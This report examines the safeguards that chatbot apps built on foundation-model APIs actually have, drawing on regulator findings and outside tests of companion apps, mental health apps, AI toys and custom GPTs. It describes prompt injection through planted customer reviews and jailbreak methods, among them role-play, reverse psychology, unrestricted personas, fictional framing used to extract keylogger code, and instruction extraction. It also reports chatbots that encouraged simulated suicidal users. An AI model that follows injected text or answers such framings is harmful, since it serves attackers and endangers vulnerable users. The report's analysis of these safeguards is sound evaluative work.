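# What safeguards third-party applications built on foundation model APIs actually implement

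## Which safeguards can an app have, and who supplies them?

A foundation model is a large AI model that one company trains on very broad data and many others can use for different purposes. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies run these models on their own computers and sell access to them, so a business can offer a chatbot without having its own model. The business's software sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back through an application programming interface (API). In this report, the provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, and the developer is whoever builds an application on it. A developer can be a software company with a security team or a shop owner who installed a chatbot in an afternoon.

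Such applications are now common on ordinary websites. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of public web pages for traces of 17 ready-made chatbot packages. They found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, including those of local governments, universities and international airports.

Some safeguards come with the model by default, and others exist only if the developer adds them. Following one message from the user to the model and back is the easiest way to tell them apart.

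### The path of one message

Suppose a small shop sells garden tools online and has a chatbot on its website. A visitor types an order number and asks where the parcel is.

A visitor's message starts in the browser, where the chat window can limit its length or require a login first. But the visitor controls the browser, and anyone with modest skill can send a request that the chat window would have blocked. The server therefore has to repeat any check made in the browser.

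Next the message goes to a server run by either the shop or the company that makes the chatbot software. In the seven packages that Kaya and colleagues studied for WordPress, the leading software for building websites, the shop's own server contacts the provider. It uses an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the shop owner's account for billing. In the ten commercial packages they studied, the message goes first to the chatbot company, which handles access to the model and gives the shop owner a dashboard of settings. The shop owner can use only the safeguards that the dashboard offers.

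Most of the developer's safeguards belong on this server. It can confirm that the visitor has logged in, cap the number of messages per hour (a rate limit), and keep a log. It can also run the text through a moderation filter, a classifier or word list that checks messages separately from the model's own refusals. The server then assembles the request for the model from the visitor's message, the earlier conversation, perhaps some passages from the shop's product pages, and the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, which users do not normally see. In this shop, it might tell the model to discuss only garden tools and orders.

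Each piece of text in the request carries a message role, a label for its author. "System" marks the developer's instructions, "user" the visitor's words, "assistant" the model's own earlier replies, and "tool" the results of outside functions. The conversation also has to be stored somewhere so that the model receives it again with each new message. Of the packages that Kaya and colleagues examined, some keep it on a server, some leave it with the provider, and some keep it in the visitor's browser, where the visitor can forge it unless the server checks what the browser sends back.

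The provider's computers receive the request before the model does. They can reject an invalid key, enforce account limits, and classify the content. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers, describes how the company sorted requests to GPT-5 by risk. An account that repeatedly passed the thresholds for high risk got an error and a warning email. If the requests continued past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cut off the account's access to GPT-5.

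Even a safeguard that the provider operates can depend on work by the developer. By default, the provider sees the shop's account but not the individual visitor, so it may have no way to single out one visitor in a thousand who is trying to extract something dangerous. OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a stable code for each end user that the developer attaches to every request. OpenAI advises developers to make the code by hashing an email address or internal user ID, which scrambles it so that no personal information leaves the shop. For visitors without a login, a code for the session will do, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. OpenAI can then block one person without affecting the shop's other customers.

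The model then processes the request. Its response depends on how the provider trained it and on the text in the request, including the developer's system prompt. The model may answer, refuse, or request a call to a tool, which is a function such as a web search, a database query or, here, an order lookup. For the lookup, the model outputs the function's name and the order number, and other software runs the lookup.

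Limits on tools belong in that software. It can check that an order belongs to the visitor asking about it, let the chatbot read orders but not change them, and hold a refund until a person approves it. If the software has no function for issuing refunds, it cannot issue one, whatever the model produces. A system prompt that asks the model to be careful with refunds is a much weaker protection, because the model may not follow it.

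The order lookup may run on the shop's server or on an MCP server, a program that offers tools to models through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. One MCP server can serve many applications. Using one also involves another party, because whoever runs the server decides what its tools can access and whose credentials they use.

The result of the lookup goes back to the model under the "tool" role, and the model writes a reply. The provider and the shop's server can each filter the reply before it reaches the user, and the server can also shorten or log it. OpenAI returns moderation scores with the generated text if the developer requests them. These scores don't block anything, so the shop's software needs a rule for handling high scores.

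### Three ways to subvert a chatbot

Most attacks on these applications work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to work on as text in the same request, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is text that exploits this to make the model depart from the developer's instructions.

In a direct prompt injection, the injected text comes from the user. A visitor to the garden shop's site might tell the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and do some programming homework. In an indirect prompt injection, the text comes from outside content that the model reads. Many chatbot packages copy text from the shop's web pages so that the chatbot can answer questions about the products, and those pages may include customer reviews. A malicious reviewer can put instructions for the chatbot in a review, and these may change the answer another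 customer gets when asking about a spade.

Kaya and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection by their target. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get something that the provider trained the model to refuse. Prompt injection also involves the developer, and the request may be harmless in itself. For example, no provider trains its model to refuse programming homework, but a shop that pays for each answer may well object to such requests, and its system prompt may be the only safeguard against them.

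### What the model brings, what the provider adds, what the developer must build

The checks along the path fall into three layers, according to who supplies them.

The innermost layer is the model's training. The provider trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons, and this training applies to every API call. Training also teaches the model which instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, contains a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* places this framework at the document's core. Researchers call the general idea an instruction hierarchy. In an application, the developer's system messages carry the most authority, and user messages and tool results carry less. This works only if each message is labeled correctly, because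 software that labels a customer review as "system" gives the reviewer the developer's authority.

The next layer is the provider's filters and monitoring, which are separate from the model. They include the risk classification and account suspensions described above. Their strictness varies between providers, and developers can often adjust it through settings.

Everything else is the developer's job. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers use the company's free moderation service or build their own filter, test their product with hostile inputs, require users to register and log in, and limit the length of user inputs and answers. Asking for a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, on child sexual abuse material, adds a visible way for users to report harmful content, a monitored queue, and a record tying each upload to a user.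 In an application of this kind, the developer is also responsible for tool limits and conversation logs, and for age checks, because a provider that sees only the developer's account cannot tell how old a user is.

The provider's layer of safeguards is easy to confuse with the developer's, because providers also sell filters. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), which uses "guardrail" to mean a safety filter placed around a model, lists OpenAI's Moderation API, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails among those that providers offer as separate services. The provider builds and runs such a service, but where it requires a separate call, it has no effect on an application that never makes that call. A company that says its product runs on a model with industry-leading safety tools may therefore be describing tools that the provider offers but the product doesn't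 use.

A filter added by the developer can sharply reduce how many harmful prompts a model answers. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports an experiment with 720 prompts labeled harmful in two test collections. The language model answered 527 of them (73.2%) without a filter, and 17 (2.4%) when the Jev filter checked the prompts first. The filter, rather than the model, was also responsible for most refusals of harmless prompts. These results depend heavily on the model, because a filter has less to catch when the model refuses more on its own.

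The inner layers also cannot provide every safeguard, because a provider writes its rules for all its customers at once. It can forbid what is harmful nearly everywhere, but only the developer knows what the application is for and which rules it needs. For example, a homework helper should avoid explicit fiction, a shop's chatbot should never promise a discount, and one customer must not see another's address.

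### Four kinds of product

How much of the developer's layer a developer can actually build depends on the kind of product.

A wrapper is an application whose main function comes from another company's model through an API. Many mobile chat apps are wrappers. The developer runs or chooses the server and can install any of the safeguards above, but the app has only the ones the developer installs.

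A chatbot plugin is ready-made software that puts a model-driven chatbot on a website, like the garden shop's. Two parties share the developer's role. The company that writes the plugin decides how messages travel and which settings exist, and the site owner fills in the settings. Each may assume the other has handled safety.

A custom assistant is a chatbot that someone has configured inside a provider's own product. The best-known examples are OpenAI's custom GPTs in ChatGPT. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, put the number of custom GPTs at three million and describe four parts. Instructions serve as the system prompt. Knowledge consists of files the builder uploads. Capabilities are built-in tools such as web search, image generation and running code. Actions connect the assistant to outside services through those services' APIs.

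The builder of a custom GPT writes no server software for the conversation itself. OpenAI runs the login, filters and storage, so the builder has no obvious place to add a moderation filter. According to OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*, builders cannot view people's conversations with their GPTs, so they cannot watch for abuse either. That leaves builders the choice of instructions, files and tools. When a GPT calls an outside service, ChatGPT may ask the user to approve the request first, but OpenAI does not audit or control what that service does with the data.

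Tool servers, including MCP servers, receive calls from models that other people's applications run. They have no chat window and usually don't receive the conversation that led to a call, so content filtering is of little use to them. Their safeguards come from ordinary software security, such as checking who is calling, giving each tool narrow permissions, and rejecting invalid arguments. Their typical failure is over-privilege, which means giving a tool more access than its task needs.

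### The retirement of custom GPTs

OpenAI is closing down custom GPTs. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Discontinuing Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) reported on 5 October that the company would move the workflows built around them to plugins, which work in both ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. These plugins are packages of reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps, and are unrelated to the chatbot plugins on shops' websites.

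The published dates apply more narrowly than the headline suggests. OpenAI's help page, as of 25 November 2026, stated that the creation of new GPTs had ended on 26 October for "affected Enterprise workspaces", which are accounts of large organisations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* give the same cutoff. FedRAMP workspaces, which fall under the US government's security programme for cloud services, can still create GPTs. "Standard retirement" follows on 11 December 2026, but FedRAMP workspaces and those with a deferral approved by OpenAI have until 28 February 2027. At the start of November, OpenAI still gave that last date as 11 February.

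The transition covers all ChatGPT plans, but OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* presents its detailed dates as those of the Enterprise transition and gives no separate retirement date for personal accounts (Free, Go, Plus and Pro). Owners of personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs. This restriction predates the October cutoff, as *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes it from a help article on 18 August. Existing GPTs on personal accounts still work, and owners with an eligible subscription can still edit them. In Business and Edu workspaces, creation depends on the workspace's settings and permissions.

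What happens to a GPT depends on where its builder made it. A public GPT from an affected Enterprise workspace is retired along with that workspace's other GPTs, even for someone who uses it from a free account, and access to the old GPT does not guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it. Studies of custom GPTs published in 2024 and 2025 therefore describe a product that is being phased out but is still in use. Their results may not apply to plugins, which combine instructions and connected apps in a new way.

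### How outsiders find out what an app does

Developers seldom publish a list of their safeguards, so researchers have to infer them. The simplest method is probing, in which the researcher uses the application as a customer would, sends test prompts and records the answers. Wu and colleagues studied custom GPTs this way. Kaya and colleagues used it to test whether shops' chatbots had ingested customer reviews. They asked 36 chatbots, on sites that displayed such reviews, why a particular customer had complained about a product, and 13 gave details from the reviews. The other 23 may also have ingested them, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots declined to discuss customers at all.

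Probing can show that a chatbot declined a dangerous request, but often not why. The developer may have installed a good filter, or may have installed nothing and benefited from the model's training. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured the share of refusals that came from the filter in systems they ran themselves. It was 0% in one setting, 41–45% in another and 99% in a third, depending on what input the filter received. The 99% figure came from a test arrangement that could not occur in a deployed system. They could tell the filter's refusals from the model's because they knew the exact words their filter returned, which an outsider does not.

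An app's responses give some clues about which safeguards it uses. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) sorts the refusals of 14 models into error messages, identical stock replies and individually worded refusals. It takes errors and stock replies as signs of a separate moderation rule, and individually worded refusals as the product of training. This is a reasonable assumption, but it may not always hold, because a developer can write a filter that varies its wording. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) presents a method for identifying which filter an application uses, but the method covers only filters that are themselves AI models, not word lists or other fixed rules. The paper treats fully closed commercial filters as a separate and harder problem.

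Refusals can be miscounted. In the Jev experiment, a program that searched for telltale phrases recorded a refusal when the model had given a harmless answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. Results can also become outdated even if nobody changes the application. When OpenAI withdraws a model, it switches the custom GPTs that used it to a similar current one, which may suddenly change what they refuse.

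Intercepting traffic shows more of how an app works. The researcher records what the browser or phone sends and receives, which can expose a key, a system prompt or a conversation history that the user could alter. This doesn't show what happens beyond the first server, so it may not reveal a moderation filter on a closed server, especially if the filter only flags messages for a person to review. Kaya and colleagues installed all 17 packages on their own test site. They could read OpenAI's logs for the WordPress packages because they held the API key. Without that access for nearly all the commercial packages, they had to question the chatbot to work out how the package labelled outside content.

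When the code is public, as it is for many WordPress plugins and MCP servers, researchers can see exactly which checks it contains, but they can't tell from the code whether the people who installed it turned those checks on, or whether it is running at all. Kaya and colleagues checked 200 websites by hand in September 2024. Of these, 180 still contained the code of a chatbot package, 162 displayed a chatbot, and 125 had one that worked.

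Two further methods can provide information that is not visible from outside an app. Regulators with the legal power can compel a company to disclose its filters, its age checks and the complaints it has received. The answers cover only the companies and questions that the regulator chose, and they are self-reported and describe a single date. Interviews with developers are the best source on motives, such as cost, haste or a belief that the provider has already handled safety. But developers who agree to talk may not be typical, and those who installed a ready-made package may not know which safeguards the package lacks.

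## Do apps check what users type and what the model answers?

Apps range from checking every user message and model reply to checking almost nothing. The most detailed evidence comes from four companion apps, which are chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners, because an Australian regulator required their makers to describe their safeguards. One company checked both messages and replies on every relevant model, while another had no checks on replies. Outside testers have since found companion apps, mental health apps and children's toys that mishandle the kinds of conversations a filter should catch.

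### How a filter works

An input filter checks a user's message before the model receives it. Depending on the result, the app's server may forward the message, answer with a stock refusal, show a crisis line number, or queue the message for a person to review. An output filter checks the model's reply in the same way, and the server holds the reply until the check finishes.

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words and phrases. It runs quickly and takes little computing power, and a developer can see exactly why it blocked something. But it misses misspellings, slang and languages that its author didn't think of, and it blocks harmless sentences that contain a listed word. A list with "kill" on it would stop the garden shop's customers from asking how to kill weeds.

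A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category. OpenAI's moderation classifier, one of three tested in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), scores a text for harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and flags it if any score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. A classifier can recognise a threat that contains no word on a blocklist, but its mistakes are harder to predict than a blocklist's, and the same text can get slightly different results on different runs.

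Developers can take either kind off the shelf. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (2025) describes several options, including OpenAI's hosted classifier, which developers cannot retrain, and Llama Guard, which can work with a developer's own categories. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails adds a layer of ready-made checks around the model. The choice matters when an app has its own rules, such as a rule against a shop chatbot promising discounts, because a classifier of the hosted type has no category for them. When Kim and colleagues gave such classifiers another system's category definitions, the classifiers still applied their own fixed categories.

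An app needs to check both the user's input and the model's output because harm can start in either. In 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested AI toys and found one that discussed sexual topics at length and raised ideas the testers had not mentioned, according to an extract in FlowingData (2025). An input filter can't catch an idea that first appears in the reply, and if it checks only what the user typed, it also misses instructions hidden in a web page or file. An output filter can catch some of these cases, but it may pass a polite, harmless-looking reply to someone in danger, and by then the app has lost its chance to respond to the user's message.

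Some dangerous conversations get past both input and output filters. Scienceline describes a test in which a researcher simulating a suicidal crisis wrote "I think I will do it" to a mental health chatbot. The chatbot replied "It's great to see that you're determined!" and asked about the plans. Neither sentence contains a word that a blocklist would catch, and both would be fine in a conversation about applying for a job. A filter could recognise the danger only if it also checked the earlier messages.

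General-purpose classifiers can also be poor at judging specialised conversations. Kim and colleagues ran three of them on 258 counselling transcripts and compared the results with human labels. Of the therapist responses that people had labelled toxic or inappropriate, OpenAI's classifier caught 9%, Google's ShieldGemma 3%, and Meta's Llama Guard 34%. But Llama Guard flagged 28% of the material, and about 90% of those flags came from a category that treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe, so it was often flagging ordinary therapy. All three classifiers had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on harmful and harmless text) between 51% and 53%, where guessing would give 50%. A small model that the researchers trained on counselling data did somewhat better, catching 51% of the bad responses with a balanced accuracy of 58%.

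These were conversations between people, and general filters aren't designed to detect bad counselling, so the numbers don't measure how well the same filters catch explicit threats or pornography. But the results suggest that adding a standard filter to a therapy app covers only a small part of what can go wrong.

### What four companion apps reported to a regulator

On 16 October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent legally enforceable notices to the companies behind Chai, Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (March 2026) summarises their answers for July to September 2025. Several companies changed their safeguards after the notices, so the answers describe only that quarter.

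The regulator asked about three kinds of harm: child sexual exploitation and abuse material, including text; material that encourages or explains self-harm, suicide or eating disorders; and pornography, including sexually explicit chat with children. It ran no technical tests to verify the answers. It also asked for error rates, but the companies could not supply them in a comparable form. Chub AI had none, Nomi no longer recorded them, Chai gave ratings of high, medium or low, and Character.AI cited other measurements. The figures therefore show only where each company reported having a check and do not measure how well the checks worked.

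The companies depended on other people's models to different degrees. Nomi comes closest to an app built on another company's model, since about 67% of its models were commercial baseline models, meaning unmodified models that another company had released commercially. Another 17% were Nomi's own, and 17% were community fine-tuned, meaning that members of an open platform had adapted and publicly shared them. Character.AI's models were 52% fine-tuned commercial models, 33% its own and 15% from the community. Chai's were 44% its own, 33% fine-tuned commercial models and 22% commercial baseline models.

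Of the four companies, Chub AI least clearly fits the description of an app built on a foundation model API. It used only community fine-tuned models, 56% of which it had fine-tuned further itself. An app that runs such models on its own computers has no provider to filter its requests or suspend its account. eSafety also does not identify which models the other three companies reached through an API, and a company can run some commercial models on its own computers too.

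The table gives the share of each company's models that had a check. "New" abuse material is material that nobody has confirmed and catalogued.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks: new child abuse material | 100% | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Input checks: self-harm | 100% | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| Input checks: pornography | 100% | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| Output checks: new child abuse material | 89% | 22% | 50% | 0% |
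| Output checks: self-harm | 89% | 22% | 83% or 17% | 0% |
| Output checks: pornography | 89% | 22% | 67% or 33% | 0% |
| Dedicated safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | All models | All models | Some models | Some models |
| Referral to help after self-harm prompts | Yes | Conflicting accounts | No | No |

Nomi has two percentages in each of two rows because eSafety's report contradicts itself. According to the report's text, 17% of Nomi's models do not have their outputs checked for self-harm, and 33% do not have them checked for pornography. The description of the accompanying figure puts these unchecked shares at 83% and 67%. One version evidently swapped the checked and unchecked shares, but it is unclear from the report which. The two versions agree on child abuse material only because exactly half of the models were checked for it.

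Some low percentages look worse than they are because they count every model a company used, including those that eSafety did not expect to have a filter, such as text-to-speech models. Character.AI checked outputs on all its relevant models. For Chai, eSafety excluded 33% of the models when it looked at inputs and 67% when it looked at outputs. That leaves 22% of Chai's models with no input check and 11% that an outside partner hosted. The partner checked inputs to the models it hosted, but nobody checked their outputs.

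Other percentages may make the companies' checks look more complete than they were, because the share of conversations that went unchecked could be much larger than the share of models without checks. eSafety published shares instead of numbers of models, but Nomi's shares are all multiples of a sixth and Chub AI's of a ninth, which would fit totals as small as six and nine. With so few models, one of them could handle most conversations. Nomi's own proprietary model was among those without input checks for self-harm or pornography, and according to eSafety's text, its main proprietary model had no output check for pornography either.

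The apps also used different checks. Character.AI ran classifiers on inputs and outputs, and set them to block more for users under 18. It also checked inputs to its adult models against word lists. Chai used a reward model, which scores replies, to steer outputs away from harmful material. Chub AI's only input check for new child abuse material was a list of words and phrases. Character.AI and Chub AI compared uploaded images with known abuse images, though Chub AI did so only on some models. Nomi accepted uploads without this check, and Chai did not allow images in chats.

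Where Nomi and Chub AI lacked filters, their explanations amounted to trusting the model. Chub AI chose models that it believed were less likely to generate adult content, but had no way to verify this. Nomi argued that it did not need a separate tool to analyse users' mood because a well-trained language model learns to detect distress and respond with empathy. This argument has some merit, since a model, unlike a word list, processes the whole conversation. But relying on the model alone leaves the app with no second check when the model is wrong.

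Chai objected for a different reason, calling sentiment analysis, which rates the emotional tone of a text, "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". It would presumably raise many false alarms in an app full of role-play, because a sad character doesn't mean the user is in distress. Chai instead used a classifier meant to identify the user's intent, and passed flagged messages to a separate model trained to tell users their message was inappropriate.

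eSafety's accounts of what that model did for people who mentioned self-harm do not match. Its key findings list Chai among the three companies that did not direct users to help. Elsewhere it reports Chai's statement that the replacement model provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". The explanation may be timing, because Chai also described a redirection system for self-harm that it was still rolling out. Character.AI directed users to help when their words matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm, and for under-18s it also ran a classifier over the model's replies. Nomi told users to stop when it detected prompts for harmful images, but did not refer them to help. Chub AI didn't look for self-harm in prompts at all, so it had nothing to trigger a referral.

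Detection did not always have consequences for the user. Nomi gave seven-day suspensions to people who repeatedly tried to generate child abuse material, a penalty eSafety considered inadequate. Character.AI banned or suspended users when new abuse material appeared in the model's output, but not when it detected prompts asking for it. Chub AI had the fewest filters but took the firmest action on the abuse images it detected. It removed them, reported them to an enforcement authority and deleted the account.

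Staff numbers help explain the differences in coverage. Character.AI had 37 safety staff: 16 moderators (11 of them contractors), five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, and 16 others. Chai had 6.5, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Nomi had seven employees in total and told eSafety that they spent time on safety, although none of them was dedicated to it.

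All four companies did some red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce harmful output. Character.AI and Chai reported doing it regularly on every model in use. Nomi and Chub AI tested only some of their models. Nomi held back models that failed its self-harm tests, while Chub AI made no changes in response to its tests during the quarter.

Complete coverage did not keep out all harmful content. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 about self-harm. Chai confirmed 504, 8 and 28 in the same categories. These counts don't show which app is safer, because Character.AI is the largest of the four companies and an app with better reporting tools will collect more reports.

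### Tests of companion and mental health apps

eSafety chose four services that were popular with children, and most researchers who test apps from outside have also picked prominent ones. None of this work provides a representative estimate of how many apps filter messages or replies. Apart from misuse tests on custom GPTs, it concentrates on companions, mental health apps and toys, and leaves out education and customer service. Like other probing, these tests usually can't separate a filter's effect from the model's.

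In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues tested 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. One researcher presented each chatbot with three scripted cases of a young person in trouble, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

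The companion chatbots referred the user to a specific source of help in 5 of 45 conversations (11%), while the general assistants did so in 22 of 30 (73%). The companions recognised that the user needed further care in 40% of conversations, compared with 90% for the general assistants. Nine of the 25 chatbots had an age check, and the researchers counted asking for a date of birth as an age check.

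Apps built for mental health did not do much better in another 2025 study, the source of the "I think I will do it" exchange. Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues sent 29 chatbot apps simulated crisis messages based on a clinical scale for suicide risk. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that none responded adequately by the researchers' criteria, with 15 rated marginal and 14 inadequate.

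According to Scienceline, 23 of the apps suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave phone numbers for a different country. App developers are well placed to fix this, because an app can usually get the user's country from the phone's settings, while the model lacks that information unless someone supplies it. Science in Poland reports that the researchers want a minimum standard for such apps that includes correct local numbers, automatic detection of suicide risk and immediate escalation.

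The largest and most recent comparison, from Singapore, is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model play six people in suicidal crisis, from a teenager to an elderly widow. It played two versions of each person, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. The researchers collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general chatbots, and used GPT-5.4 to label the replies.

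A conversation counted as high-intensity if it contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging the plan or discouraging professional care. This was true of 77% of conversations with Replika and 85–93% with the Character.AI characters. Among the general chatbots, the rate was 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, 17% for GPT-5.5, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83% for Grok 4.3. Grok's rate was higher than Replika's, so a chatbot from the company that makes the model is not necessarily safer than a companion app.

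Crisis referrals differed even more, at 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general chatbots. The companion apps' low rate is hard to reconcile with Character.AI's statement to eSafety that it directed users to help when they used listed terms, but both may be accurate. The 5.4% also covers Replika, the tests took place in mid-2026, and the simulated users sometimes wrote in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, which an ordinary term list could miss. The app may also have shown a help notice outside the chat, where a transcript would not include it.

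Character.AI's replies consistently matched the seriousness of the risk in 62–88% of conversations without a plan, depending on the character, but in only 17–28% of those with one. This is despite the fact that explicit talk of a plan should be easier to detect than vague despair. Liao and colleagues caution that the labelling model may apply a stricter standard to explicit crises. They also could not determine whether the failures came from system prompts, training, product design or other controls.

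The models that apps are built on are improving. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on an August test in which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. The leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, so an app may be safer now than in 2025 simply because its developer switched to a newer model. But most models still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. An app that relies only on its model's training has the same weakness.

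### Tests of children's toys

AI toys put a voice chatbot inside a stuffed animal or robot, often for children much younger than the model's provider intended. A coalition of child safety groups quoted in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) said that one plush bunny sold for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms set a minimum age of 13. The toy's developer therefore has to add the protection a small child needs.

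Some developers add guardrails for sensitive topics. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found them in all three of the popular toys it covers, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Testers using accounts for children aged 6 to 13 still judged 27% of the outputs unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm, drugs and unsafe role-play. They combined free play with questions designed to probe the toys, so a child in ordinary use might hear unsuitable answers less often.

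The assessment blames how developers build these products, adding child-safety layers to a model trained on adult internet content. Parental monitoring was an unreliable backup. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys*, the web version of the assessment, notes that "real-time" alerts about risky content arrived late and that transcripts for parents left out words without explanation.

Long conversations are a particular weakness. In 2025, PIRG tested four AI toys for children between 3 and 12. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as Curio's Grok rocket, FoloToy's Kumma bear, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Some would discuss sex in depth or explain where to find matches and knives. Two of the seven toys PIRG tested for its 2026 report, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. Daily Voice reports that their filters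 became less reliable as the conversation went on. A test of only one or two questions could easily miss such failures.

PIRG's repeat tests also show how much depends on the developer. Alilo promised a rigorous review after its bunny gave sexually explicit answers in 2025, but the bunny gave them again a year later. FoloToy temporarily suspended sales of its AI toys after its Kumma bear held long conversations about sex in 2025. In the 2026 tests, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long.

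## Are custom assistants easier to misuse than the model underneath?

In the most direct comparison available, custom GPTs were only slightly easier to misuse than the model without customisation. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested each of 688 custom GPTs with its own set of prompts and ran the same sets on plain GPT-4. The custom GPTs broke OpenAI's rules at least once on 55.5% of the sets, and GPT-4 did so on 52.6%. A larger study from Macquarie University concluded that over 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection. Its results show that many GPTs gave harmful answers, but they are much weaker evidence on whether customisation was the cause.

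### Seven tests on GPTs from OpenAI's store

*Unsafe by Design?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset of 349,000 custom GPTs from OpenAI's GPT Store. The Macquarie researchers drew a random 5% sample, dropped 1,813 GPTs that were no longer available, and kept 14,904. A program then opened GPTs in a web browser, typed prepared prompts and collected the replies. OpenAI's usage limits allowed the researchers' two accounts 100 prompts every three hours. They estimated that a single test on the whole dataset would take about a year and a half at that rate.

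Three of the seven tests used a trick to get around the model's refusals: a dangerous request framed as role-play, a request phrased as its opposite (reverse psychology), and an order to adopt a persona without restrictions. Three others asked for material a criminal could use: a phishing email in a bank's name, a social engineering message that exploits a victim's social media posts, and malware that records keystrokes. The last test tried to extract the GPT's own instructions, and over 92% of the GPTs revealed them.

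The researchers also tried the prompts on eight OpenAI models without customisation. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

| Test | Custom GPTs that failed | Plain models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 96.51% | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.5 |
| Phishing email | 91.22% | None |
| Social engineering | 80.08% | None |
| Malware | 69.47% | GPT-4, GPT-4o mini |
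| Reverse psychology | 51.38% | o1, o1-pro, o3-mini, o3-mini-high |
| Unrestricted persona | 5.98% | GPT-4 |

These percentages come from far fewer than 14,904 GPTs. The category counts add up to 4,648, which is also the total that produces the 96.51% figure. About two-thirds of the sample had no category or belonged to the store's "Other" category, and the researchers tested only 200 GPTs from each of those two groups, so these GPTs count for much less in the results than they do in the store.

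The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many GPTs failed all seven tests. Its introduction puts the share at 31.36%, but its detailed results give that figure as the share that failed six. The counts by category support the detailed results. Only 2.47% failed all seven, and 0.47% passed all seven. The paper also claims that over 95% lack adequate protection, but it sets no threshold for what counts as adequate.

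### What a failed prompt shows

Ogundoyin and colleagues scored each reply as vulnerable if it was the kind of response the attack was meant to produce, and as not vulnerable otherwise. This definition leaves open how much usable detail a vulnerable reply had to contain. The detail matters because a story that mentions a bomb in passing is much less dangerous than one with working instructions.

People find such replies hard to judge. In a check on 30 exchanges, three members of Rodriguez and colleagues' team independently judged whether the replies broke OpenAI's rules. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.826 for direct requests but only 0.126 for role-play and storytelling prompts. The study's highest failure rate therefore comes from the type of prompt on which human judges agreed least, though the Macquarie role-play request may have been easier to judge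 because it was more blatantly dangerous.

A GPT can fail a test and still have a safeguard. When the Macquarie researchers first asked directly for the keystroke recorder, the GPTs refused. They produced it only after the researchers put the request in a fictional scene, a well-known trick for getting around safeguards.

All four plain non-reasoning models also failed the role-play test. A custom GPT that failed it may therefore have been no weaker than the model underneath, and its builder may have done nothing to cause the failure.

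The phishing result is harder to explain. None of the eight plain models wrote the email, but 91% of the custom GPTs did. The sample included GPTs for every sort of purpose, and there is no obvious reason why instructions for making slides or planning meals would make a model more willing to impersonate a bank. The difference may be due to chance, since the study reports a single verdict per model on each test and a model can refuse a request once and accept it the next time. Or the custom GPTs may have been running on a different version of the model from the ones the researchers tested separately.

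The unrestricted persona test gave the opposite result, with plain GPT-4 failing and 94% of the custom GPTs passing. The two sides of the comparison probably differed in some way besides customisation. Otherwise, if those GPTs ran on GPT-4, the result would suggest that customisation made them safer.

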